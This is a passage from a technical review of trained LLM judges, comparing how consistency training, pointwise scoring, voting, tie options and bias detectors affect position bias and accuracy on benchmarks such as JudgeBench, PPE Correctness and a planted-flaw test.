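The measures do not fit the identity exactly in every row, probably because some outputs contained no readable verdict.

On PPE Correctness, ordinary training on single orders raised per-order accuracy by 3.6 points. Adding the second order barely changed the number of flips, as the earlier calculation for duplicated data suggests. The consistency reward raised consistent accuracy by 4.8 points, while per-order accuracy fell by 0.5, which is within sampling error. The reward thus made the judge more consistent but no more accurate, and the share of pairs on which it was right in neither order rose by nearly six points.

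On *JudgeBench*, the consistency reward's gain of 3.4 points in consistent accuracy is within the sampling error. The verdicts that still changed with the order of the answers also favored one order. With the reward, the judge was right only in the original order on 24 pairs and only in the swapped order on 67. Without it, the judge was right only in the original order on 74 pairs and only in the swapped order on 33. The reward therefore seems to have reversed the judge's position bias on this test without removing it.

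A judge can have a low flip rate and still be inaccurate. EvalPlanner, the judge trained by DPO on the same pairs, flipped on 25.7% of pairs in PPE Correctness, less often than any of these versions of J1, but its per-order accuracy was only 52.7%. Increasing the size of the judge improved both measures. The 70-billion-parameter J1, trained on both orders without the consistency reward, reached a per-order accuracy of 72.6% and flipped on 21.9% of pairs.

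### Why consistency still matters

If a developer shows a judge each pair of answers once, in random order, the judge's expected accuracy equals its per-order accuracy. EIS-GRPO and the consistency reward hardly changed per-order accuracy, but a more consistent judge still has practical advantages.

Whoever chooses the order of the answers can influence a biased judge's verdict, as ChatGPT's verdicts on Vicuna showed. Randomising the order makes comparisons fair on average, but the verdict on an individual pair still depends on chance. This matters when a single verdict decides which answer a user sees or which example enters a training set.

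Consistency also saves computation. The usual safeguard against position bias is to judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. On *JudgeBench*, both orders gave the same verdict on 81% of pairs after EIS-GRPO, compared with 69% before, so skipping the second call changes fewer results.

The disadvantage of fewer flips is that developers lose useful warnings. A developer who checks both orders can send flipped pairs to a person or a stronger judge, but this check misses errors when the judge prefers the wrong answer in both orders. After EIS-GRPO, the check flags fewer pairs in *JudgeBench* and misses more wrong verdicts.

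### Comparison with larger judges

Xu and colleagues report that J4R, with 7 billion parameters, roughly matches trained judges more than four times its size. The table includes RM-R1 judges that started from models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The last two columns use the consistency figures from the appendix.

| Judge | PPE Correctness, both orders correct | JudgeBench, both orders correct | ReasoningJudgeBench, both orders correct | ReasoningJudgeBench, consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench, per-order accuracy |
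|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J4R, 7B | 49.1% | 56.9% | 45.0% | 81.0% | 54.6% |
| RM-R1, 14B | 47.8% | 46.9% | 43.7% | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| CompassJudger, 32B | 50.7% | 54.6% | 46.5% | 74.0% | 59.5% |
| RM-R1, 32B | 54.7% | 54.3% | 46.4% | 66.4% | 63.2% |

J4R's consistent accuracy is close to that of both 32-billion-parameter judges on JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench. RM-R1-32B leads J4R by more than five points on PPE Correctness, mainly because it scored 79.0% in mathematics, compared with J4R's 64.4%.

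J4R compares less favourably on per-order accuracy, where RM-R1-32B scores nearly nine points higher on ReasoningJudgeBench. RM-R1-32B's per-order accuracy would be lower than calculated if it often failed to give a readable verdict. The two judges are right in both orders about equally often, but RM-R1-32B is wrong in both on 20% of pairs and J4R on 36%. When RM-R1-32B's verdict stays the same after a swap, it is right 70% of the time, compared with 56% for J4R. The larger judge, RM-R1-32B, seems to be better at recognising correct answers, but J4R is right in both orders about as often because it changes its verdict less often after a swap.

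On *JudgeBench*, J4R uses roughly a thirtieth of the computation per judgement that RM-R1-32B does, because it is a smaller model and writes about 270 tokens per judgement rather than about 1,790.

General models with no special training as judges have also become more consistent. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found a median flip rate of 17% on *JudgeBench* among 16 such models, slightly below J4R's 19%. The rates varied widely. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 38.0% of pairs and Llama 3.3 70B on 25.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on *JudgeBench* than on MT-Bench, although MT-Bench is easier.

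### Other methods

The closest competing method is the permutation-aware GRPO of Zheng and colleagues, which combines a joint advantage with a reward for agreement. They trained on Chatbot Arena votes, keeping only pairs on which Llama 3.1 8B had flipped. They trained Llama and two Qwen3 models, again averaging three runs for each. The table compares plain GRPO with the full method.

| Model and test | Right in both orders, plain GRPO | Right in both orders, full method | Wrong in both orders, plain GRPO | Wrong in both orders, full method |
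|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | 34.8% | 45.3% | 27.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench | 69.3% | 72.0% | 13.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, RewardBench | 80.2% | 80.6% | 6.5% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, JudgeBench | 45.1% | 43.4% | 29.1% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, MT-Bench | 73.7% | 74.8% | 16.9% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, RewardBench | 83.9% | 86.6% | 7.5% | 5.5% |

Qwen3-8B's result on *JudgeBench* is the best evidence that training against position bias can also improve judgement, because the model was right in both orders more often and wrong in both less often. Some of the gain may come from more readable verdicts, since plain GRPO's reported per-order accuracy is about three points lower than the other two measures imply. But the 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on *JudgeBench* with the full method than with plain GRPO.

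The low scores Zheng and colleagues report for untrained models should also be read with caution, because those models had to answer without reasoning. When the untrained Llama 3.1 8B reasoned first, it judged 58.0% of MT-Bench pairs correctly in both answer orders, compared with 22.2% without reasoning. The model trained with plain GRPO reached 65.4%, so most of its apparent gain on this test came from being allowed to reason.

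Another test changed the order of the answers and their labels separately. When only the letters A and B were swapped, the trained Llama judge stayed consistent on 79.0% of *JudgeBench* pairs. When the answers were swapped but kept their letters, it stayed consistent on only 45.5%. The remaining bias on this test therefore depends much more on position than on the letter. Training had always changed both together, which may be why the judge was less consistent when only the order changed.

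Two other groups tested their judges in both orders. *ReflectRM* (2026), which trains a judge to reflect on its own judgements, reports average gains of 10.2 points in consistent accuracy and 3.7 in standard accuracy over five tests. If both averages cover the same pairs, higher standard accuracy accounts for over a third of the gain in consistent accuracy, a larger share than for EIS-GRPO, and the percentage of pairs judged wrongly in both orders rose by nearly three points. *ConsistRM* (2026), in which the judge generates its own training labels, also reports substantially less position bias.

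Randomizing the order of answers during training may be enough to remove a judge's overall preference for one position. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes Rubric-ARM, an 8-billion-parameter judge that first writes criteria and then applies them. The researchers randomized the order of the answers during its training. Across six tests of chat and instruction following, reversing every pair changed Rubric-ARM's accuracy by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 4.6 for RM-R1-7B and 22.1 for RRM-7B. On one instruction-following test, RRM-7B scored 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other.

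This does not show how often Rubric-ARM flips, because flips in opposite directions cancel. It also does not show that shuffling helped, because there was no run without shuffling to compare against. An earlier version of the judge, trained only by SFT, already varied by just 2.5 points.

In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a judge of creative writing favoured the second response after initial fine-tuning. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of verdicts for the first response moved towards 50%, but it still varied considerably between training batches. This variation fell only when the researchers weighted the advantages to counter position bias.

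### Effects on judging chat

Xu and colleagues trained J4R only on mathematics and reading comprehension, then tested it on three other tasks: helpfulness and safety (HHH), long answers to general questions (LFQA) and summaries written to follow instructions (InstruSum).

| Test | CompassJudger-7B before | CompassJudger-7B after | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
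| HHH | 83.3% | 77.8% | 72.4% | 76.5% |
| LFQA | 70.0% | 67.7% | 50.8% | 62.7% |
| InstruSum | 64.2% | 66.9% | 51.8% | 60.8% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that specialised training makes a strong judge lose some of its general ability but improves a weak one on all three tasks. The second claim has better support. The percentages correspond to about 221 pairs for HHH, 260 for LFQA and 411 for InstruSum, so the weak judge's gains on LFQA and InstruSum are more than twice their standard errors. The strong judge's losses, 12 pairs on HHH and six on LFQA, are within the sampling error. Xu and colleagues do not report consistency on these tests after training, so it is unclear how much of the weak judge's gain came from fewer verdicts changing with the order of the answers.

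A training set that includes chat may avoid such losses. Most of J1's training pairs came from chat prompts, and the 8-billion-parameter judge trained on both orders kept its starting model's score of about 93% on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs. On the difficult chat pairs, its accuracy rose from 46.1% to 80.3%. These scores come from showing the judge each pair in only one order.

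## Choosing how to question the judge

The way to use a trained judge that takes the least compute is to run it once on each pair of answers, with the two answers in random order. With more calls, a developer can run the judge on the opposite order, have it score each answer separately, sample it repeatedly, or have a second model check the verdict.

| Method | Calls per pair | What it gains | What it leaves |
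|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison in random order | 1 | Fair results on average over many pairs | Single verdicts that depend on the order |
| A separate score for each answer | 2 | No influence from the order of the answers | Ties |
| Comparison in both orders | 2 | A warning when the verdict flips | Errors that are the same in both orders |
| k votes in one order | k | Less random variation | Any steady preference for a slot |
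| k votes split between both orders | k | Less random variation and less influence from the slot | Errors that are the same in both orders |
| Comparison checked by a bias detector | 1, plus the detector and any second attempt | Some protection against other biases, such as length | The detector's own errors |

A judge that runs code can also check some answers within a single call.

### Scoring each answer alone

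Whitehouse and colleagues trained pointwise versions of J1 on the same 22,000 pairs as the pairwise ones. They put the two answers of each pair into separate prompts, and the judge gave each a score from 0 to 10, with at most one decimal place. The judge received a reward of 1 if the better answer got the higher score. The labels only had to show which answer was better, so nobody had to decide what score each answer deserved.

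The table compares the pointwise judges with the best pairwise version at each size. Pointwise scores can tie, but they cannot depend on the order of the answers. "Right" means that a pointwise judge gave the better answer a higher score, or that a pairwise judge gave the correct verdict in both orders. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Judge and test | Right | Ties or flips | Wrong | Right, counting ties and flips as half |
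|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise, PPE Correctness | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 58.3% |
| 8B pointwise, PPE Correctness | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% | 58.5% |
| 70B pairwise, PPE Correctness | 61.2% | 21.9% | 16.9% | 72.2% |
| 70B pointwise, PPE Correctness | 65.0% | 13.7% | 21.3% | 71.9% |
| 8B pairwise, JudgeBench | 45.4% | 26.0% | 28.6% | 58.4% |
| 8B pointwise, JudgeBench | 57.7% | 8.0% | 34.3% | 61.7% |
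| 70B pairwise, JudgeBench | 60.0% | 20.6% | 19.4% | 70.3% |
| 70B pointwise, JudgeBench | 60.0% | 16.6% | 23.4% | 68.3% |

At 8 billion parameters, the pointwise judge leads the pairwise judge by 9.9 points on PPE Correctness and 12.3 on JudgeBench. At 70 billion, the lead shrinks to 3.8 points on PPE Correctness and disappears on JudgeBench. The larger pairwise judge narrowed the gap even though it was trained without the consistency reward used for the smaller one.

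Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that pointwise judging is better by the stricter measure. But most of its lead comes from pairs where the pairwise judge flips and the pointwise judge picks an answer, rightly or wrongly. On PPE Correctness, the 8-billion-parameter judges score almost the same when ties and flips count as half correct. The pointwise judge is right on more pairs, but it is also wrong, with no tie to signal the error, on 36.8% of pairs, while the pairwise judge is wrong in both orders on 27.4%. On JudgeBench, the pointwise judge leads by three points when ties and flips are counted this way, which is within the sampling error.

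Averaging several scores per answer breaks most ties. With 32 scores per answer, accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 53.8% to 60.7% for the smaller pointwise judge and from 65.0% to 74.8% for the larger one. (The larger judge's five subject scores average 77.8%, so at least one of the printed figures is wrong.) Scoring a pair this way takes 64 calls, but the scores can be reused when the same answers appear in other comparisons.

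In theory, comparing two answers should be easier than judging one. In the AIME problem, the difference between 21 and 70 points the judge to b = 49, so it only has to check whether that base works. A judge that sees only the answer 21 has to find the missing base itself. Whitehouse and colleagues found that a pairwise judge, which scored both answers in one prompt, gave the better and worse answers scores that were further apart than a pointwise judge did. They attribute this to the direct contrast between the answers.

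However, a wider gap does not make the ranking more accurate. Comparison has little advantage on questions with a correct answer, as the last column of the table shows. It has a clearer advantage on human preferences between chat replies, where one reply is often only slightly better. On this part of PPE, the 70-billion-parameter judge agreed with people on 66.3% of pairs when it compared the replies and on 50.6% when it scored them separately. Averaging 32 scores raised agreement for separate scoring to 65.1%, so ties probably caused most of the difference.

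### When the order of the scores matters

Scoring answers separately does not remove every effect of order. Many prompts include a rubric that describes each score, so the judge still chooses from an ordered list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested six open models on five-score rubrics, rotating the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would therefore choose each position 20% of the time.

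On SummEval, the collection of rated summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), while GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, moving a criterion to another place in the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

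Such shifts can change which answer ranks first. The researchers ranked four answers to each prompt by their scores with a fixed rubric order, and again by their average scores over ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may come from ties, which are common among whole-number scores but rare among averages.

Averaging over a few orders corrects most of the bias. Three orders achieved 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders achieved. The pointwise J1 avoids this problem because it gives a number in response to a prompt that doesn't describe the individual scores.

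### Combining the two orders

A developer who has the judge compare two answers in both orders needs a rule for combining the verdicts. The usual rule is to keep the verdict if both orders agree and call the pair a tie if they do not. A tie is reasonable if the answers are about equally good but unhelpful if one of them is wrong.

If the developer breaks these ties by tossing a coin, the expected accuracy is the same as for a single call in random order. The second call therefore helps identify unreliable choices without making the final choices more accurate. On *JudgeBench*, J4R was right on 70% of the pairs where both orders agreed, while a single verdict on a pair where they disagreed is no better than a coin toss.

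Averaging the log-odds from both orders can settle some cases where the judge's preference flips with the order, because it also uses the strength of each preference. If the odds for answer A are 9 to 1 when A comes first and 1 to 2 when it comes second, this is a tie under the usual rule, but averaging gives odds of √(9 × 0.5), or about 2.1 to 1, in favour of A.

This requires scores or probabilities, not just verdicts. For a judge that reasons before answering, the probability of the final letter is less informative, because the written reasoning has usually already determined the answer. The developer can instead sample several judgements in each order and count how often each answer wins.

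### Letting the judge call a tie

The judge can also be allowed to declare the answers equal. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* tested this with four judges. Four open models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and the researchers kept every summary to about a tenth of the article's length so that length would not decide the comparison.

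When these judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries changed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs. In those pairs, they usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last. This pattern held in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, so a developer can reverse the direction of a judge's bias by moving the article.

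The table shows what happened with the article first when the prompt also offered "Equal" as a verdict:

| Judge | Flips when forced to choose | With "Equal": same slot in both orders | With "Equal": equal in one order only | With "Equal": same winner in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 24.0% | 13.7% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 12.8% | 26.4% | 48.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 14.3% | 24.2% | 53.3% |
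| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 69.8% | 0.1% | 30.2% |

The first three judges reversed their choice less often, but they now called many pairs equal in one order and picked a winner in the other, so total disagreement between the orders rose. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "Equal", yet it reversed its choice more often when it had that option. Across both layouts, offering "Equal" increased total disagreement in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout.

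The researchers then had the judges assess four criteria separately, including factual consistency and fluency. They also added a reflection step, in which the judge wrote notes on each summary separately before comparing them, and used the same notes for both orders. Together, reflection and the "Equal" option cut total disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging the criteria without either.

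But much of this agreement consisted of ties. The judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. In every combination, they picked a consistent winner less often than with neither measure. For GPT-5-mini with the article last, the share of consistent winners fell from 50.1% to 13.2%. The study has no human ratings, so it cannot show whether the judges were right to call so many ties.

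A tie is a reasonable verdict on two similar summaries, but it is always wrong when only one of two solutions reaches the correct answer. For such pairs, "Equal" is useful mainly for letting the judge abstain so that someone else can decide.

### Voting over repeated samples

A developer can also ask the judge the same question several times and take the majority verdict. Xu and colleagues used this method to compare J4R with larger judges at equal computation, which they estimated as twice the number of parameters times the number of output tokens.

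They drew the votes at random from a pool of 128 judgements per prompt and repeated the draw 100 times. The table shows consistent accuracy on *JudgeBench*:

| Larger judge | Its score with one judgement per order | J4R votes per order at the same cost | J4R's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-14B | 50.3% | 2 | 57.9% |
| CompassJudger-32B | 54.6% | 4 | 62.0% |
| RISE-Judge-32B | 46.9% | 9 | 64.1% |
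| RM-R1-14B | 46.9% | 12 | 64.5% |
| Self-Taught-Evaluator-70B | 48.6% | 15 | 64.6% |
| RM-R1-32B | 54.3% | 30 | 64.9% |

J4R scored 56.9% without voting, already ahead of all these judges on this test. Voting added eight points, almost all within the first nine votes. The larger judges were tested without voting, so the comparison doesn't show which judge a developer with a large budget should choose. The formula also omits the compute needed to process the prompt, which contains two long answers. This favours J4R if each vote is a separate call that processes the whole prompt again, but not if the votes can share that processing.

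Whitehouse and colleagues found smaller gains from voting when they showed each pair in one order only. With 32 votes, the 8-billion-parameter pairwise J1 rose from 59.2% to 61.9% on PPE Correctness, and the 70-billion-parameter version from 72.9% to 73.7%. The smaller judge gained 6.6 points in mathematics but only 0.9 on following instructions. Part of the contrast with J4R comes from the use of consistent accuracy, which requires two correct verdicts and so improves when voting removes random errors from either one.

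Voting in one order cannot correct a steady preference for a slot, because every vote has the same preference. It can even make the result worse. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. A single call in random order is right 60% of the time. With ten votes in one randomly chosen order, the majority is right 99.9% of the time if the better answer comes first but only 10% if it comes second, or 55% on average. Splitting the same ten votes evenly between the two orders raises this to 78%. (These figures assume independent votes and a coin toss when the votes are tied.)

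The rubric experiments in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* support this. Repeating one fixed order ten times gave only 8% of the improvement that ten different orders gave. That test used almost no randomness, so the repeated scores were nearly identical. But in a separate test, raising the temperature as high as 1 left the position bias about the same.

### Instructions and bias detectors

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore the order of the answers. The prompts for J4R and J1 include this instruction, yet both judges still change their verdicts on many pairs when the answers are swapped. A similar instruction in the rubric experiments reduced the estimated bias by only 1%. Showing the judge two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by 34%.

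Asking for better reasoning can help more than asking for fairness. Another paper called *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies on five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The judges could always declare a tie. One test used 400 MT-Bench pairs with human labels, and another used 200 pairs from LLMBar, where the worse answer has superficially attractive features. The averages below give the five judges equal weight.

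| Strategy | Calls | Agreement with labels, MT-Bench | Agreement with labels, LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 1 | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Rubric with five criteria | 1 | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| Both orders, disagreements become ties | 2 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Both orders with rubric and reasoning | 2 | 68.2% | 70.9% |

The two-call strategies raised scores on MT-Bench and lowered them on LLMBar, mostly because only MT-Bench has ties among its labels. About a quarter of the MT-Bench labels are ties, but with the minimal prompt four of the five judges called a tie on only 3% to 4% of pairs, so a rule that creates more ties can match more labels. One answer in each LLMBar pair is always better, so every tie counts as an error. The lower LLMBar score does not mean that the judges became worse at telling the answers apart.

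Step-by-step reasoning was the best choice on LLMBar and needed only one call. Much of its average gain came from Claude Sonnet 4, which rose from 74.0% to 87.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve.

Soumik also concludes that position bias in these judges is now negligible, but bases this on 50 pairs of identical answers, on which a judge can declare a tie. On MT-Bench, combining both orders raised ties from 12 to 54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 14 to 83 for GPT-4o. Many of their verdicts must therefore have changed between the two calls, whether from the order or from random variation.

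A separate model can also look for signs of bias in a verdict. Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), trained what they call a Reasoning-based Bias Detector. It works with closed models because it leaves the judge's parameters alone:

1. The judge gives a verdict.
2. The detector reads the question, the answers and the verdict, writes an analysis, and decides whether the verdict is biased.
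3. If the detector finds bias, the judge reads the analysis and decides again.
4. The cycle repeats until the detector finds no bias or reaches a set limit.

The researchers made training examples by changing something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers. They labelled a verdict as biased if the judge was right before the change and wrong after it. A larger reasoning model wrote the analyses, and the researchers trained the detector on about 1,700 of them. The detector covers bias from position, length, tone and false claims about what most people prefer.

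With the 8-billion-parameter detector, the share of chat pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by an average of 7.2 points across eight judges. Accuracy on the swapped pairs rose by less than one point. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share judged correctly in both orders rose from 53.4% to 55.8% with an instruction to avoid bias and to 61.4% with the detector. The detector takes about 1.5 seconds per example on one H100 GPU, plus the time for any second verdict.

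The detector may partly act as a second judge. Every verdict labelled as biased in its training data is also wrong, so when there are only two answers, a warning of bias is effectively advice to choose the other one. For position bias, asking again in the opposite order is a more direct test and takes only one call. A detector is more useful against a preference for long answers, which swapping the order cannot reveal. Yang and colleagues tested it on *JudgeBench* for length and false majority claims, but not for position, so its effect on flips in hard reasoning problems is unknown.

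### A choice for 1,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of solutions and can afford 4,000 calls to J4R. If J4R performs as it does on *JudgeBench*, it will be right in both orders on about 570 pairs, wrong in both on about 240, and change its verdict with the order on about 190. The developer can also use a stronger judge that costs ten times as much per call and is right on 80% of pairs.

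| Plan | Cost in J4R calls | Expected correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| J4R once per pair, random order | 1,000 | 665 |
| J4R in both orders, coin toss on flips | 2,000 | 665 |
| Stronger judge on 400 pairs, coin toss on the rest | 4,000 | 620 |
| Stronger judge on 333 random pairs, J4R once on the rest | 4,000 | 710 |
| J4R in both orders, stronger judge on the 190 flips | 3,900 | 722 |

Voting on every pair is a poor use of the 4,000 calls, which would allow two votes in each order. In Xu and colleagues' test, this raised consistent accuracy by only one point, or about ten pairs in 1,000.

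The last plan is best if the stronger judge is also right on 80% of the flipped pairs. But these pairs are probably harder than average, and if its accuracy on them falls below about 74%, giving it random pairs works better. Random pairs would also work better if the stronger judge cost only five times as much as J4R, because the 4,000-call budget would then cover 750 of them and give about 766 correct choices. If a person has to settle the doubtful cases at hundreds of times the price of a call, looking for flips first is a much better use of the money.

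## Whether correct verdicts rest on correct reasons

Xu and colleagues designed EIS-GRPO on the view that a judge whose verdict changes with the order of the answers is guessing at random. The error counts on ReasoningJudgeBench only partly fit this view, and they cannot show how a judge reached its verdict. Some newer studies also examine the reasons judges write for their verdicts.

### Random verdicts and fixed habits

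Repeating the same prompt can separate random guesses from a fixed habit, such as always picking the first answer.

*Beyond Correctness* (de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical judges, had Llama 3.1 8B judge each pair three times with random sampling. The share of pairs it judged correctly at least once was 8 percentage points higher than the share it judged correctly all three times. If it had tossed a coin for every verdict, the gap would have been 75 points (7/8 minus 1/8), so coin tosses could account for at most about 11% of the pairs. But the judge failed on a quarter of the pairs that involved extracting trial details or calculating clinical values, so most of its errors were probably stable across the three runs.

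This model's results on ReasoningJudgeBench looked random, though the medical pairs are a different task. A researcher has to read the judge's reasons to find out whether stable verdicts come from a habit or from something in the answers.

### One planted flaw

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built a test in *Tampered ML* in which the right reason is known in advance. They took experiments from 981 machine learning papers that leading conferences selected as highlights. For each experiment, a language model wrote a faithful proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 then planned a single methodological flaw and edited it into a copy. A typical proposal has about 1,050 words, and the typical edit changes 2% of the text. The judge reads the research question and both designs, and picks the sounder one.

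The most common flaw, in about a fifth of the pairs, is a confounded comparison. The edit changes a second factor along with the method under test, so the experiment cannot show which caused the result. Other edits use a metric that does not match the claim, or let information from the test data leak into training.

Automatic checks removed pairs in which the edit made no real difference to the experiment, could be recognised only with the original paper, or left wording that gave it away. The researchers also dropped pairs that a panel of models solved in both orders, so the remaining 1,858 pairs are harder than a random selection would be.

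Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning examined 210 pairs and confirmed a real and consequential flaw in 166. The sample deliberately included many pairs that strong models had got wrong. After correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the test is valid, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 91%. Among pairs that all three of the strongest models at the time had missed, the reviewers confirmed a flaw in only 66%. Some apparent errors by the best judges are therefore reasonable disagreements over whether the edit made the design worse. Only one reviewer saw each pair, so the study cannot measure how often reviewers would disagree.

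Claude Opus 5 chose the original design in both orders on 77.9% of pairs. Claude Fable 5 did so on 79.6% of the pairs it answered, but declined to answer 7.8% of the test. Opus 4.6 was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs, although its per-order accuracy was about 66%. Its choice changed with the order on 47% of pairs, and it was wrong in both orders on about 10%.

In tests by Norman and colleagues, Opus 4.6 had flipped on only 3.8% of MT-Bench pairs, and on even fewer in *JudgeBench*. Invalid pairs make up only about 14% of the new test, so they cannot explain its higher flip rate. Removing easy pairs raises the rate, but the task is also different. In *JudgeBench*, a judge can solve the problem and compare results. In the new test, it has to work out how a small change in procedure affects the conclusion, which it cannot do by calculation alone.

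Random guessing would not produce these results either. If it caused Opus 4.6's flips on 47% of pairs, it would also make the model wrong in both orders on about 23%, more than twice the actual share. For most models, when only one order led to a correct verdict, it was usually the one with the original design first. These models could simply tend to choose the first design.

### Reading the reasons behind half-right pairs

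Ebadian and colleagues tested for such a habit on pairs that a model had judged correctly in exactly one order. They gave another model, Claude Opus 4.7, the reasoning from that order and a description of the planted flaw. The reasoning had to name the altered detail, describe the alteration correctly and explain why it was a flaw in the same way as the description to count as a full match. The table shows six of the 19 models they examined. The flip rates follow from the number of pairs judged correctly in exactly one order.

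| Model | Flip rate | Reasoning matched the planted flaw | Right detail, different reason | No flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 23% | 92.6% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 47% | 92.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 90.4% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 86.4% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 75.7% | 24.3% | 0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 29% | 73.5% | 25.9% | 0.6% |

A judge can identify a flaw when the answers appear in one order and miss or excuse it when they are swapped. In one pair, the tampered design left certain failures out of a win rate. The model called this exclusion a warning sign when the original design came first, but praised it for isolating the effect under study when the original came second.

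Even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders, several models reported less confidence and reasoned for longer when the original design came second. The effect was strongest in the Opus models and much weaker in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but suspect that reading the flawed design first affects how the model judges the original.

If judges often have the ability to get flipped pairs right, it should be possible to recover some of the lost verdicts, and changing the prompt did so. On 896 hard pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. Training for consistency might recover such verdicts too, though for J4R it also increased the number of consistent errors.

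The check is limited because a model graded the reasons, and that model came from the same family as several of the models under test. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 regraded 80 of the full matches and agreed with the original grade on 79 and 73 of them, respectively. One grader's mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain the full matches, but all three graders could make the same mistakes.

A bigger difficulty is that the two designs are almost identical, so a model that picked the first out of habit and then looked for a justification would find little to criticise except the altered detail. Naming that detail is weak evidence of understanding. Explaining correctly why it matters is stronger evidence, but the model could still have chosen first and found the explanation afterwards. The check covered only the order in which the model was right. Grading the other order in the same way would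 show how often the model criticises the sound design just as specifically.

The pairwise format also helps models by pointing them to the difference between the designs. When models scored each design separately from 0 to 100, every model was 4 to 19 points less accurate than its per-order accuracy in comparisons. Opus 5 was still the most accurate, at 68.8%. Opus 4.6's accuracy fell the least, presumably because separate scoring also removed its strong position bias.

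### Details that pass for rigour

Ebadian and colleagues also read the reasoning models gave when they chose the flawed design. Often the reasoning identified the relevant issue but gave it too little weight. Some models treated extra detail as a sign of rigour. In one pair, the flawed design let a little of the answer leak into the training captions, and the model chose it because it disclosed the leak. Others took common practice in a field as proof that a method was sound, or repeated the flawed design's own justification. A few relied on apparent recollections of the published paper, some of them wrong.

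These examples come without frequencies, so they cannot show which mistake matters most. Testing whether verdicts flip when the order is reversed can reveal position bias, but not a preference for detail or convention, which can favour the same design in both orders.

### What a reward for the verdict leaves untrained

Most of the judges described so far were trained with rewards that do not depend on the reasons behind a verdict. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how such a reward affects the judge's reasons.

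The human explanations come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared pairs of responses and explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into points, such as "exceeds the length limit", and left out vague praise. The judge lists five reasons before its verdict, and another model matches them with the human points. Each reason can match only one point, so a single broad remark cannot count for several. Rationale consistency is the average share of human points that the judge's reasons match.

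In one example, a user asks for short advertisements, of at most 100 characters, for a game called Tips. The experts preferred response B, mainly because response A never names the game and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 identified both faults. The smaller o3-mini also chose B, but because B carries the label "Under 100 Characters" and uses emojis. Its rationale included none of the four reasons the experts gave. Across the whole test, the two models chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

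Even the best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human points. This score can understate the quality of a judge's reasons, because a judge gets no credit for a valid reason that the experts did not mention, and with five reasons it cannot recover all the points on a pair that has six or seven. The measure is more useful for comparing judges than as an absolute score. Comparisons seem reliable, because replacing the model that does the matching barely changed the scores.

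Wang and colleagues call correct verdicts with poor reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers to a model that hides its aims during training, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the judges did so.

They then trained judges with GRPO, using either a reward for the verdict alone or that reward multiplied by a score for the reasons. A wrong verdict earns zero, whatever the reasons. The score is average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. Suppose the experts made four points and the judge lists three reasons, of which the first and third match. The first match counts 1/1 and the second 2/3, because two of the first three reasons match. The score is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the first and second reasons matched, it would be (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

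The combined reward also lets GRPO learn from groups in which every verdict is correct, because rollouts with better reasons receive higher rewards. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

| Training | Human points recovered, HelpSteer3 | Human points recovered, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
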